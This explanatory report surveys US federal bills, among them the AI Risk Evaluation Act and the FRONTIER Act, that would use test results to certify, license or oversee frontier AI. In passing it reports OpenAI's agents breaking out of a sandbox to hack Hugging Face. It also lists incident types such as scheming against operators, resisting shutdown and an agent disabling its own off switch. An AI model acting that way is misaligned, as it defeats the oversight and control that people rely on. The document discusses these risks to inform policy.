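# Using Test Results to Certify, License and Oversee Advanced AI: US Federal Proposals

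## Standards, certificates, licenses and the federal bills that would use them

No US federal law requires developers of advanced AI models to get government approval before releasing them. Developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, and some also agree to let a government office test them. Since 2023, members of Congress have made several proposals that would turn parts of this arrangement into legal duties. Under most of them, tests of what a model can do, or of how well its developer has guarded against misuse, would help determine the developer's obligations to the government and whether an official may intervene.

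The proposals mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at the leading edge of capability. Several of the bills identify such a model by the amount of computation used to train it, usually with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a U.S. Senate bill, would also have required owners to report any data center able to run 10²⁰ operations per second for training such models. At full capacity, a data center of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days. Because computing power is a rough proxy for danger, the bill would have had the Commerce Secretary recommend any changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could actually do.

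### What each term would demand of a developer

People in this debate use "certified", "audited" and "licensed" loosely, and the differences between them matter most in the days before a model's release. In a made-up example, a company called Larkfield has trained a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it on Monday. Over the past three years, Larkfield has taken in $9 billion in revenue and spent $14 billion on AI development.

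An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Suppose a developer, Larkfield, tests its frontier model Heron by giving 20 planning problems relevant to biological weapons to people with no training in biology. Those working with Heron solve 12, and those working without any frontier model solve 7. Under S. 5616, the relevant result would be the difference of five problems, because the bill measures risk against what a person could do without such a model. The results alone have no legal effect, so Larkfield can still release Heron.

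A standard is a written requirement or method for checking a system or a developer. It is not legally binding unless a law makes it so. A standard might set how Larkfield must run the biology test, or how often Heron's refusals may fail when a determined user tries to get around them. The *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, or S. 3312, would have had the Commerce Department write testing standards for "critical-impact" AI systems, its category for the highest-stakes uses. Each standard would have had to be practicable and "stated in objective terms", and Commerce would have sought public comment on it at least every two years.

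Certification is a formal statement that a system or process meets a standard, and it matters who signs it. Under S. 3312, the organization responsible for the system would have certified to the Commerce Secretary that the system complied. The version that the Senate Commerce Committee reported in December 2024 dropped the word "self-certification" from the heading but kept the sentence below it. If Larkfield's certificate proved wrong, the Secretary would then have issued an order to fix the problem. Under the version introduced in 2023, the Secretary could ban deployment only after an intentional violation.

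Heron might not even have counted as a critical-impact system. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wanted Congress to add advanced general-purpose AI to the definition. It also wanted the Secretary to be able to block a release if the reported information showed an unacceptable risk of harm. That power would make the certification scheme more like a licensing scheme.

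The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before the U.S. House as H.R. 9925, would require a yearly outside audit of any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Each such developer would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its plan. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings.

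If Heron stays within the limit set in Larkfield's plan, the auditor will find no breach, even if that limit is lax. An auditor who finds a breach can only report it. The Attorney General could then go to court, because the bill legally requires Larkfield to follow its plan.

Registration puts a developer on a government list. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield could not lawfully develop, deploy or operate Heron without paying a fee and keeping a current statement on file at the Commerce Department with its name, offices, principal owners and contacts. The filing does not include test results, and the registration provisions give officials no ground for rejecting a complete one. Registration can therefore block a release only if the company has not done its paperwork. The penalty for that is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year, which is about 0.12 percent of Larkfield's annual revenue.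 The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction.

A license is government permission to do something that is illegal without it. An official judges the application and can refuse it. If Heron needed a license, Larkfield would submit the biology result with the rest of its evidence, and could not go ahead with Monday's release until the government approved it.

Oversight is a broader term for continuing supervision before and after release, including incident reports, repeat tests and orders to withdraw a model. A government can oversee models extensively without licensing any of them. For example, the FRONTIER Act would not require anyone to approve Heron, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development or use by emergency order after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

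### What a license can attach to

Calls to "license AI" don't specify whether the license would apply to the model, the developer or the auditor. That choice changes what the test results must show.

S. 5616 came closest to licensing the model. Larkfield would have run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and submitted the results. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited deployment if it found the risks insufficiently mitigated. Strictly speaking, this power is a veto rather than a permit, because the office could have chosen not to review Heron, and Larkfield could have deployed it unless the office prohibited it. But it resembles a model license because the evaluation covers Heron itself, and Larkfield would have needed a new evaluation for Heron 2.

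Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed in September 2023 to license the developer. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, has the full text of their short *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit the companies. Larkfield could presumably release Heron 2 under its existing license. A bad test result would then matter mainly as a sign that the company's precautions were failing. The framework also makes registering information about models part of licensing, so it distinguishes registration from licensing less sharply than this report does.

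Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, such as Larkfield, would have to retain one. The IVO's review would go further than the annual audit because it would assess whether Larkfield's plan was good enough. Commerce would examine the IVO's methods and independence, but no official would ordinarily rule on Heron.

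### The government's own testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, and was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Because this testing is voluntary, a poor result does not in itself give anyone the power to block a model's release.

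Some of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design and maintain nuclear weapons. Their staff have classified knowledge that a civilian standards office lacks and that is needed to tell whether a model's answer about such a weapon is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. This is one reason to house compulsory testing in the Energy Department, as Hawley and Blumenthal now propose. Hawley makes a modest case for their bill, saying he thinks the administration already does some of this testing informally and he would like "a little more process around it", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

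### The proposals since 2023

Inside Global Tech (2023) reported when the framework came out that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. The testing bill that he and Hawley introduced two years later, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), defers the question of licenses. It would require developers to take part in Energy Department testing, with no pass mark, and the department would then recommend what rules Congress should write. S. 5616 was introduced on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended, and lapsed along with S. 3312.

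The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. As Saxena (2026) explained in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors broke it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went separately to Energy and Commerce as the FRONTIER Act, and LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lists the Science Committee.

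More proposals followed in early September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, over the summer. On 12 September the heads of several leading developers called for a slower pace, adding to the pressure on Congress. WLRN listed the proposals at that point in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposal to permanently ban "superintelligence". Enforcing the ban would require testing, because their definition covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", and someone would have to measure that. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising S. 3312.

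| Date | Proposal | Main idea | Form or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2023 | Blumenthal-Hawley framework | License for developers | Blueprint, not a bill |
| Nov. 2023 | S. 3312 (Thune, Klobuchar and others) | Federal testing standards; organizations certify their own systems | Reported from committee Dec. 2024; lapsed Jan. 2025 |
| Dec. 2024 | S. 5616 (Romney, Reed and others) | Review of frontier models, with power to prohibit release | Lapsed Jan. 2025 |
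| Sept. 2025 | S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Compulsory Energy Department testing | Referred to committee |
| March 2026 | Blackburn draft | Broad federal AI law | Discussion draft |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Research, workforce and safety package; limits on state law | Discussion draft, later split up |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte, Trahan and others) | Registration, audits, licensed IVOs, emergency orders | Referred to committee |
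| Sept. 2026 | Sanders-Casar proposal | Ban on superintelligence; temporary pause in advanced AI development | Announced 3 Sept. |
| Autumn 2026 | Warner-Schatz-Kim effort | Separate effort by three Senate Democrats | Not enacted |
| Autumn 2026 | Cruz-Klobuchar effort, with Thune | Revision of S. 3312 | In negotiation in Sept. |
| Nov. 2026 | Revised FRONTIER provisions (Trahan) | More incident reporting; audits of AI systems that help build new models | Reported rewrite |
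| Nov. 2026 | SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Bipartisan House proposal | Outline |

Some other bills would let officials stop a model without creating a certification or licensing scheme. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, for instance, would have developers maintain the means to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

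### The legal position in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. No federal statute licenses frontier models, their developers or their auditors, and none requires developers to certify a model against a safety standard. Lawmakers were pressing hard to include AI provisions in the year-end defense bill, but those provisions deal with exports of AI chips.

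California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety statutes, which is why preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state ones, is so contentious. The June draft would have displaced state laws on how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The preemption would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Supporters say this would replace a patchwork of state laws with one set of rules, while opponents say it could replace working state duties with weaker federal ones. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is closer to the opponents' view. Roll Call reported that she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak and that she wants independent testing.

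The other fight in September was over whether Congress should act at all. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China. President Donald Trump called the alarm a "hoax". No bill had enough support to advance. But Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported milder tools. He listed disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing, but not licensing.

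The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, so it is unsettled who would write a licensing bill. Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Her version would override only state AI laws less stringent than the federal one, which partly meets Cantwell's objection.

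Obernolte had hoped in September for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December. Any bill not enacted before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The new majority will need Republican votes to legislate. With every member voting, the 56 Democratic senators need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and, on the count of 259 House Democrats, 31 in the House.

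## The AI Risk Evaluation Act: test first, write the rules afterwards

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department test the largest models first and then advise Congress on the rules. Most federal proposals instead start with a rule and add some way of checking that developers follow it. The bill is short. Section 4 lists developers' duties, section 5 sets up the testing program, and the rest is definitions and statements of purpose.

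### What developers would have to do

Section 4 covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an "advanced" AI system, which the bill defines by the usual threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. These developers must take part in the program and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy whatever the Secretary needs for it, including the code, the training data and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). No one may deploy an advanced system without meeting both duties. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access to the system, whether by selling it or by publishing it for free download.

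A developer that breaks these rules pays at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Larkfield, the made-up company with about $3 billion in annual revenue, would pay at least $365 million for a year of refusal, or about 12 percent of its revenue. That is a hundred times the FRONTIER Act's penalty for failing to register. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged the fine "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies". That is less obvious for a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, since the minimum fine for a year would be 1 percent of its revenue, although the bill sets no maximum.

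The fine also applies to a developer that refuses to cooperate before it has released anything. The bill doesn't make clear how early the duty to cooperate begins. A developer can be covered while it is still "taking steps to initiate a training run", but an advanced system is one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount of computation. If Larkfield were halfway through training Heron 2, its lawyers could argue that no advanced system existed yet and that the company had no obligations to the department.

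The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, analyzed the bill favorably in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), but criticized it for requiring no disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. The bill is a little stronger than that on finished models, because the Secretary can demand material on a model that the developer uses only in-house. But the developer has no express duty to tell the department that such a model exists, so officials may not know to ask.

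### A duty to be tested, with no pass mark

Suppose that Energy Department testers get around Heron's safeguards in an afternoon and then have it correct the errors in a plan for making a nerve agent. The department must give Larkfield a formal report that identifies the risk. But Larkfield has taken part in the program and handed over everything the Secretary asked for, so it can release Heron the next morning without fixing anything. The bill requires testing, but it sets no score that a model must reach and gives the Secretary no power to refuse a release. Any licensing requirement would have to come from a later law.

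Early press accounts described a stricter bill than the actual text, which neither sets safety criteria nor requires approval before deployment. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met "required safety criteria". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, referred to "testing and approval before deployment".

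A developer could still have to wait, because the bill doesn't define "participate". The department might decide that signing a testing agreement is enough, or that a developer has not participated until the last test is over. On the second reading, Heron's release would depend on how fast the department worked. The Secretary could keep asking for more material, and the bill sets no deadline for the department. S. 5616, by contrast, limited the government's review to 90 days.

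Reason quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill gives no one a veto, but a department that wanted to delay a model's release could probably do so. Congress could address this with one sentence letting a cooperating developer deploy after a fixed number of days, whether or not the tests were finished.

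A bad result might also have consequences under other laws. In 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. No AI licensing law was in force at the time. Officials who can already restrict a model would presumably want to read the Energy Department's reports.

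### What the department would do with the results

Section 5 gives the program eight activities, the first three of which are testing. The department must offer standardized and classified tests to collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". It must try to get around each model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those it expects real attackers to use. Where feasible, it must also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations, in which the testers presumably would not know whose model they were testing.

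Two more activities mainly serve the developers, who would get the formal report on the tests and the department's recommended measures for containing and reducing the risks. The other three serve lawmakers. The department would help develop standards and regulatory options, assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

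The Act's main product is a plan for permanent federal oversight. Under section 5(c)(2)(B), the Secretary must recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures "specifically informed by testing and evaluation data". The same clause calls for "alignment between identified risks and regulatory responses". The plan must also include proposals for monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing, and for any new agency or funding that permanent oversight would need.

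Alignment in this sense means that a reader could trace each recommended rule to a test result and check that every serious result has a response. Suppose the tests show that Heron gives dangerous help only after someone has altered its weights to remove its refusals. That finding would support a rule on keeping the weights secure, but not a rule that Heron must refuse more requests, since the attacker would have removed the refusals anyway.

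Read strictly, the clause would stop the Secretary from recommending anything about risks that the tests can't measure, but the phrase "informed by" is probably loose enough to allow other evidence.

MIRI says the recommendation "can include" standards, certification and licensing, but the clause requires all three. Read literally, it would make the Secretary recommend licensing requirements even if the tests found very little danger. That fits badly with testing first, because it decides part of the recommendation before anyone has run a test. Congress could ignore the recommendation, or rewrite the clause so that the Secretary assesses whether a license is needed at all.

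### What 270 days of testing could teach

Suppose Congress passes a reintroduced version of the bill and it becomes law on 1 March 2027. The department must set up the program within 90 days, by 30 May. The plan is due on day 360, which is 24 February 2028. If setup takes the full 90 days, the department has at most 270 days for testing, analysis and writing. It must then update the plan at least once a year until the program expires after seven years, on 1 March 2034, unless Congress renews it. On a yearly schedule, the sixth update would be due five days before the program expires.

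The bill provides no new money, as Coyle (2025) pointed out in *Review*, on a blog about chemical security. The department would have to start with the people and computers its laboratories already have. As an invented example, suppose one evaluation took 45 days and two teams worked in parallel. They could finish 12 evaluations in 270 days, or eight if the department kept the last 90 days for analysis and writing. At that rate, the department could perhaps evaluate each leading developer's best model once, with little time for the models that replace them.

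Eight evaluations could still show whether current models give real help with weapons and how long their safeguards hold against experts. They could also show whether developers' own test reports match what government testers find, which may be the most valuable result for Congress. If the results agreed closely, Congress would have some reason to let companies certify their own models, with spot checks. The case for outside testing or licensing would be much stronger if government testers kept finding dangers that the companies had missed.

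The department could not learn from this how well test results predict harm. If Heron took a forbidden action in 3 of 1,000 test runs and customers ran it ten million times a day, it would take 30,000 forbidden actions a day, provided the customers' tasks resembled the tests. Checking that estimate requires reports of what goes wrong in use. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted by Biometric Update, said that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", and urged lawmakers to add adverse-event reporting. S. 2938 has no standing system for such reports, so the department would struggle to estimate the "likelihood" of incidents that the bill tells it to study.

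The political calendar is also tight. On these dates, the first plan would reach Congress in a presidential election year, about ten months before that Congress ended. Lawmakers would then have to agree on a second bill, and any rules under it would be very unlikely to take effect before 2029.

### Which incidents a laboratory can measure

The definition of an "adverse AI incident" covers five kinds of event, and attempts at any of them. The five kinds include both a model escaping human control and a model damaging the job market.

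| Kind of incident | What a laboratory could measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | How often a model breaks instructions or resists shutdown in staged tasks | How often it does so in real work |
| Risk of weaponization by an adversary | How much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it | Which adversaries have the intent and the materials |
| Threat to critical infrastructure | Whether the model can break into a replica of a utility's control system | How well real utilities defend themselves |
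| Scheming, meaning deception of the people in charge | How often the model misleads its operators in staged tasks | Deception that the testers fail to notice |
| Erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets | Whether the model can do certain jobs or surveillance tasks | Whether employers and governments use it that way, and with what effect |

The mismatch between the harms the bill lists and what tests can measure is clearest for labor markets. Testers might find that Heron does a bookkeeper's work at a tenth of the cost. Whether employers then dismiss their bookkeepers depends on how much they trust Heron, what the law lets them delegate, and whether cheaper bookkeeping brings in more business. Evidence of dismissals would come from payrolls rather than tests. Reason also considers the prospect of AI soon replacing workers overblown. The bill's wording adds a further difficulty,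 because it refers to "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Read literally, the "and" means that a collapse in employment would count only if civil liberties and competition eroded too.

Loss of control has the opposite problem, since a laboratory could find far too much of it. The bill lists seven forms, any one of which is enough, and the first includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that uses 120 words when an operator tells it to answer in 100 meets the definition, as does an agent that disables its own off switch. Only the last of the seven forms mentions harm. Testers who applied the definition as written could record thousands of incidents for every model. Those counts couldn't justify a rule without some scale of severity, which the bill doesn't provide.

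For a first round of tests, the department would do best to focus on weapons, cyberattacks, and the few kinds of disobedience by AI systems that could do serious damage. It could leave labor and civil liberties to agencies that collect data on them.

### The case for the bill, and the objections

In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Josh Hawley's office, Hawley argues that the risks of AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported" and that Congress needs better information about them. Blumenthal says that companies have rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. Congress would also need to agree on less to pass their bill than to pass a licensing law, because senators who fear human extinction and senators who suspect the risks are exaggerated can both vote to find out what the models do.

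Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar appeal. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* quotes him as saying that Congress has to get serious about oversight if Silicon Valley is right that AI could surpass human intelligence.

Critics worry about trade secrets. Coyle objected that nothing in the bill would stop the Energy Department from sharing developers' information, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. The objection about the Freedom of Information Act is weaker than it looks, because that act already exempts trade secrets and properly classified material. But the bill has no rules on which other agencies may see the information, or on how the department must protect its copy of the weights. Anyone who stole that copy could run the model without the developer's monitoring.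 Congress would need to add these rules before asking companies to hand over their weights.

Reason also argues that the bill would divert developers' time and resources from keeping the United States dominant in AI. Five Senate Democrats have made nearly the opposite argument about the government's current informal process. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before their planned release to other partners. In August, MeriTalk reported that the White House had prepared a framework for this testing but had not made its contents public. The senators warned that sudden, unexplained restrictions could push customers toward Chinese models, and they asked for a process set out in law. On this view, a published testing duty could help American developers if it came with a deadline.

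The bill's secrecy weakens its sponsors' own case. Blumenthal promised that the program would be "providing the public with the information necessary" to benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls. But the bill calls for classified testing, sends the test reports to the developers and the plan to Congress, and doesn't require anyone to publish anything. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the public needed more information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

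Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon would help others build one. The five Democrats asked the administration for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, and S. 2938 could require the department's plan to take the same form.

The bill names nationalization among the options that the department should develop if superintelligence seems likely. Reason called this ominous, while MIRI took it as a sign that the sponsors were taking superintelligence seriously. The department would only draw up proposals, and the bill gives it no power to take over a company. Still, developers would be handing their code and weights to the same department that was planning how the government might nationalize them, which could make them less forthcoming. The clause also covers "other strategic measures", so Congress would lose very little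 by deleting the reference to nationalization.

MIRI also wants the Secretary to recommend in the plan how the United States could get assurance that no one abroad is building superintelligence unsafely, most likely through international agreements. Tests of American models can't provide that assurance.

### The same text in Blackburn's draft

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put most of S. 2938 into Title VI of a much larger discussion draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*. Title VI keeps the duties, the fine, the eight activities, the deadlines and the seven-year limit. It drops the opening section, where the sponsors said they aimed to make regulatory decisions "on the basis of empirical testing", but that section imposed no duties, so the omission changes little in practice. Like the original bill, Title VI,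 headed "Risk-based framework for AI systems", sets no pass mark.

The rest of the draft would make the test results more useful. Title II would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, which is far better evidence about labor markets than laboratory tests could provide. Title VII would let people sue developers for harm. Someone suing Larkfield for failing to warn of a danger would have to prove that the company knew of it or should have foreseen it. An Energy Department report identifying the danger before release would be strong evidence, if the claimant could get it. Larkfield could still release Heron after a bad result, but at greater legal risk.

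### The push for a vote in September 2026

A year after introducing the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders to hold a vote on it. In their letter, they cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites and systems, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

S. 2938's ban on deployment would not have applied to the best-known of that summer's incidents, the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running them safely, and the bill does not count running agents inside the company as deployment. Earlier tests by the department might have revealed the danger, but only if officials had known to ask for the model.

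The House was about to recess for six weeks, until after the election. In the Senate, the bill was before the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, was negotiating a different measure with Thune and Klobuchar. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the negotiators were considering a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. They were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Their approach starts with a rule and uses tests to enforce it, but Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Data from a program like the one in S. 2938 could help settle that.

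Some of the bill's early supporters now wanted more than it offered. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged the Senate to make independent evaluation mandatory and to let the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI. S. 2938 would require testing but leave binding standards for later. After a summer of incidents, these groups were no longer willing to wait for a year of test results before asking for rules.

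Two weeks later, Hawley was promoting liability instead. He proposed making companies pay for damage by recklessly designed agents, and letting prosecutors charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes but failed to build reasonable safeguards. He summed this up as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. By November, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had put forward an AI Agent Accountability Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among the bills that could shape the next session. Under such a law, prosecutors and claimants would still have to show what a company knew about its agents, and compulsory testing would give them a record of that knowledge.

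## Choosing what is tested, by whom and with what access

A law that relies on testing has to settle which models it covers, who tests them and what the testers get to see. Mistakes in these choices are hard to make up for later, because even good testing can't produce results for a model the law doesn't cover.

### Coverage by computation

The great practical advantage of a rule based on training operations is that a developer can apply it before training starts. For a language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words it trains on). For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token,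 so only these "active" parameters count.

Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or 1.02 × 10²⁶, which is just over the 10²⁶ threshold in most of the bills. Training it on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, though users would struggle to tell the two models apart.

The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would make such trimming harder because it also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer of the smaller model used another 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the bill would cover the model. S. 2938 doesn't say whether later training counts, which leaves more room to dispute whether a model is covered.

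Efficiency gains are a bigger problem than trimming. Suppose that better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability each year with a third of the computation needed the year before. Larkfield's model Heron took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. After one year a rival could match it with exactly 10²⁶, which is not "greater than" 10²⁶, and after two years with a third of that. Neither bill would cover the rival's model, although it would be as dangerous as Heron.

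Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and would review them at least every two years to see whether "an increase is warranted". Under the same section, the Under Secretary is to aim for the level that best captures dangerous models, taking efficiency into account. But efficiency gains are a reason to lower the thresholds, so the Under Secretary could conclude that they should be lower and have no power to change them.

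S. 2938, as introduced, lets the Energy Secretary propose any new definition, including one with a lower computing threshold or one not based on computation. The change takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which requires a vote in both chambers and normally the president's signature. This process is slow, but it can widen or narrow the definition.

The European Union has a faster method. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, and its AI Office can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared these rules with state laws in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It reported that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

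CSIS concluded that state laws with a 10²⁶ threshold would in practice cover only those three models and their developers. That inference is shaky because Epoch's figures are outside estimates. Anthropic's Mythos isn't among the three, although its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Mythos may be below the threshold, or Epoch may not have had enough information to place it above. Officials would also have trouble telling which models exceed the threshold, since neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act makes developers routinely report how much computation they used. Adding that number to the FRONTIER Act's registration form would cost companies almost nothing.

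### Coverage by company size

Several proposals also set a company-size threshold, mainly to spare small firms the cost of compliance. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers and measures revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 and Blackburn draft | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department testing |
| June 2026 draft | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Published safety plan; review by an IVO |
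| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large | The same, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published safety plan; yearly audit; registration |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing review by an IVO |
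| California and New York | Models above 10²⁶ operations from developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety plan; incident reports |
| EU AI Act, top tier | Models from 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office | Evaluation; risk reduction; incident reports; cybersecurity |

The revenue threshold for the June draft comes from the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. That draft would have required an IVO review for a company with $2 billion in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending over three years, while the FRONTIER Act would require only the yearly compliance audit for the same company.

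The FRONTIER Act's tiers require both revenue and spending, which leaves a serious gap. A company could spend $12 billion on AI in three years and sell nothing because it uses its best model only for internal research. It would meet the top tier's spending threshold but not the middle tier's revenue threshold, so it would not have to publish a plan or undergo an audit or IVO review. It would have to report on the model only if it deployed the model or had a critical safety incident. Congress could fix this by letting spending alone trigger the duties.

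The bill adds together the revenue and spending of affiliates so companies can't escape it by splitting up. But it defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary the parent owns directly. A court might well read it more broadly, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "directly or" before that phrase.

Some state legislators have tried to regulate cheap but capable models. A Michigan bill would cover a model that cost over $5 million in computation if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. CSIS thought the likely target was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported cost of about $6 million. An earlier version of New York's law covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one). New York dropped that wording, and CSIS pointed out that other techniques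 might also produce small, powerful models.

### Coverage by measured capability

The most direct rule would cover any model that can do certain dangerous things, regardless of its cost. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it targeted. A capability rule would cover those smaller models too, but someone would have to test a model to determine whether the law requires testing it.

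OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, an inexpensive measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its progress on the measure.

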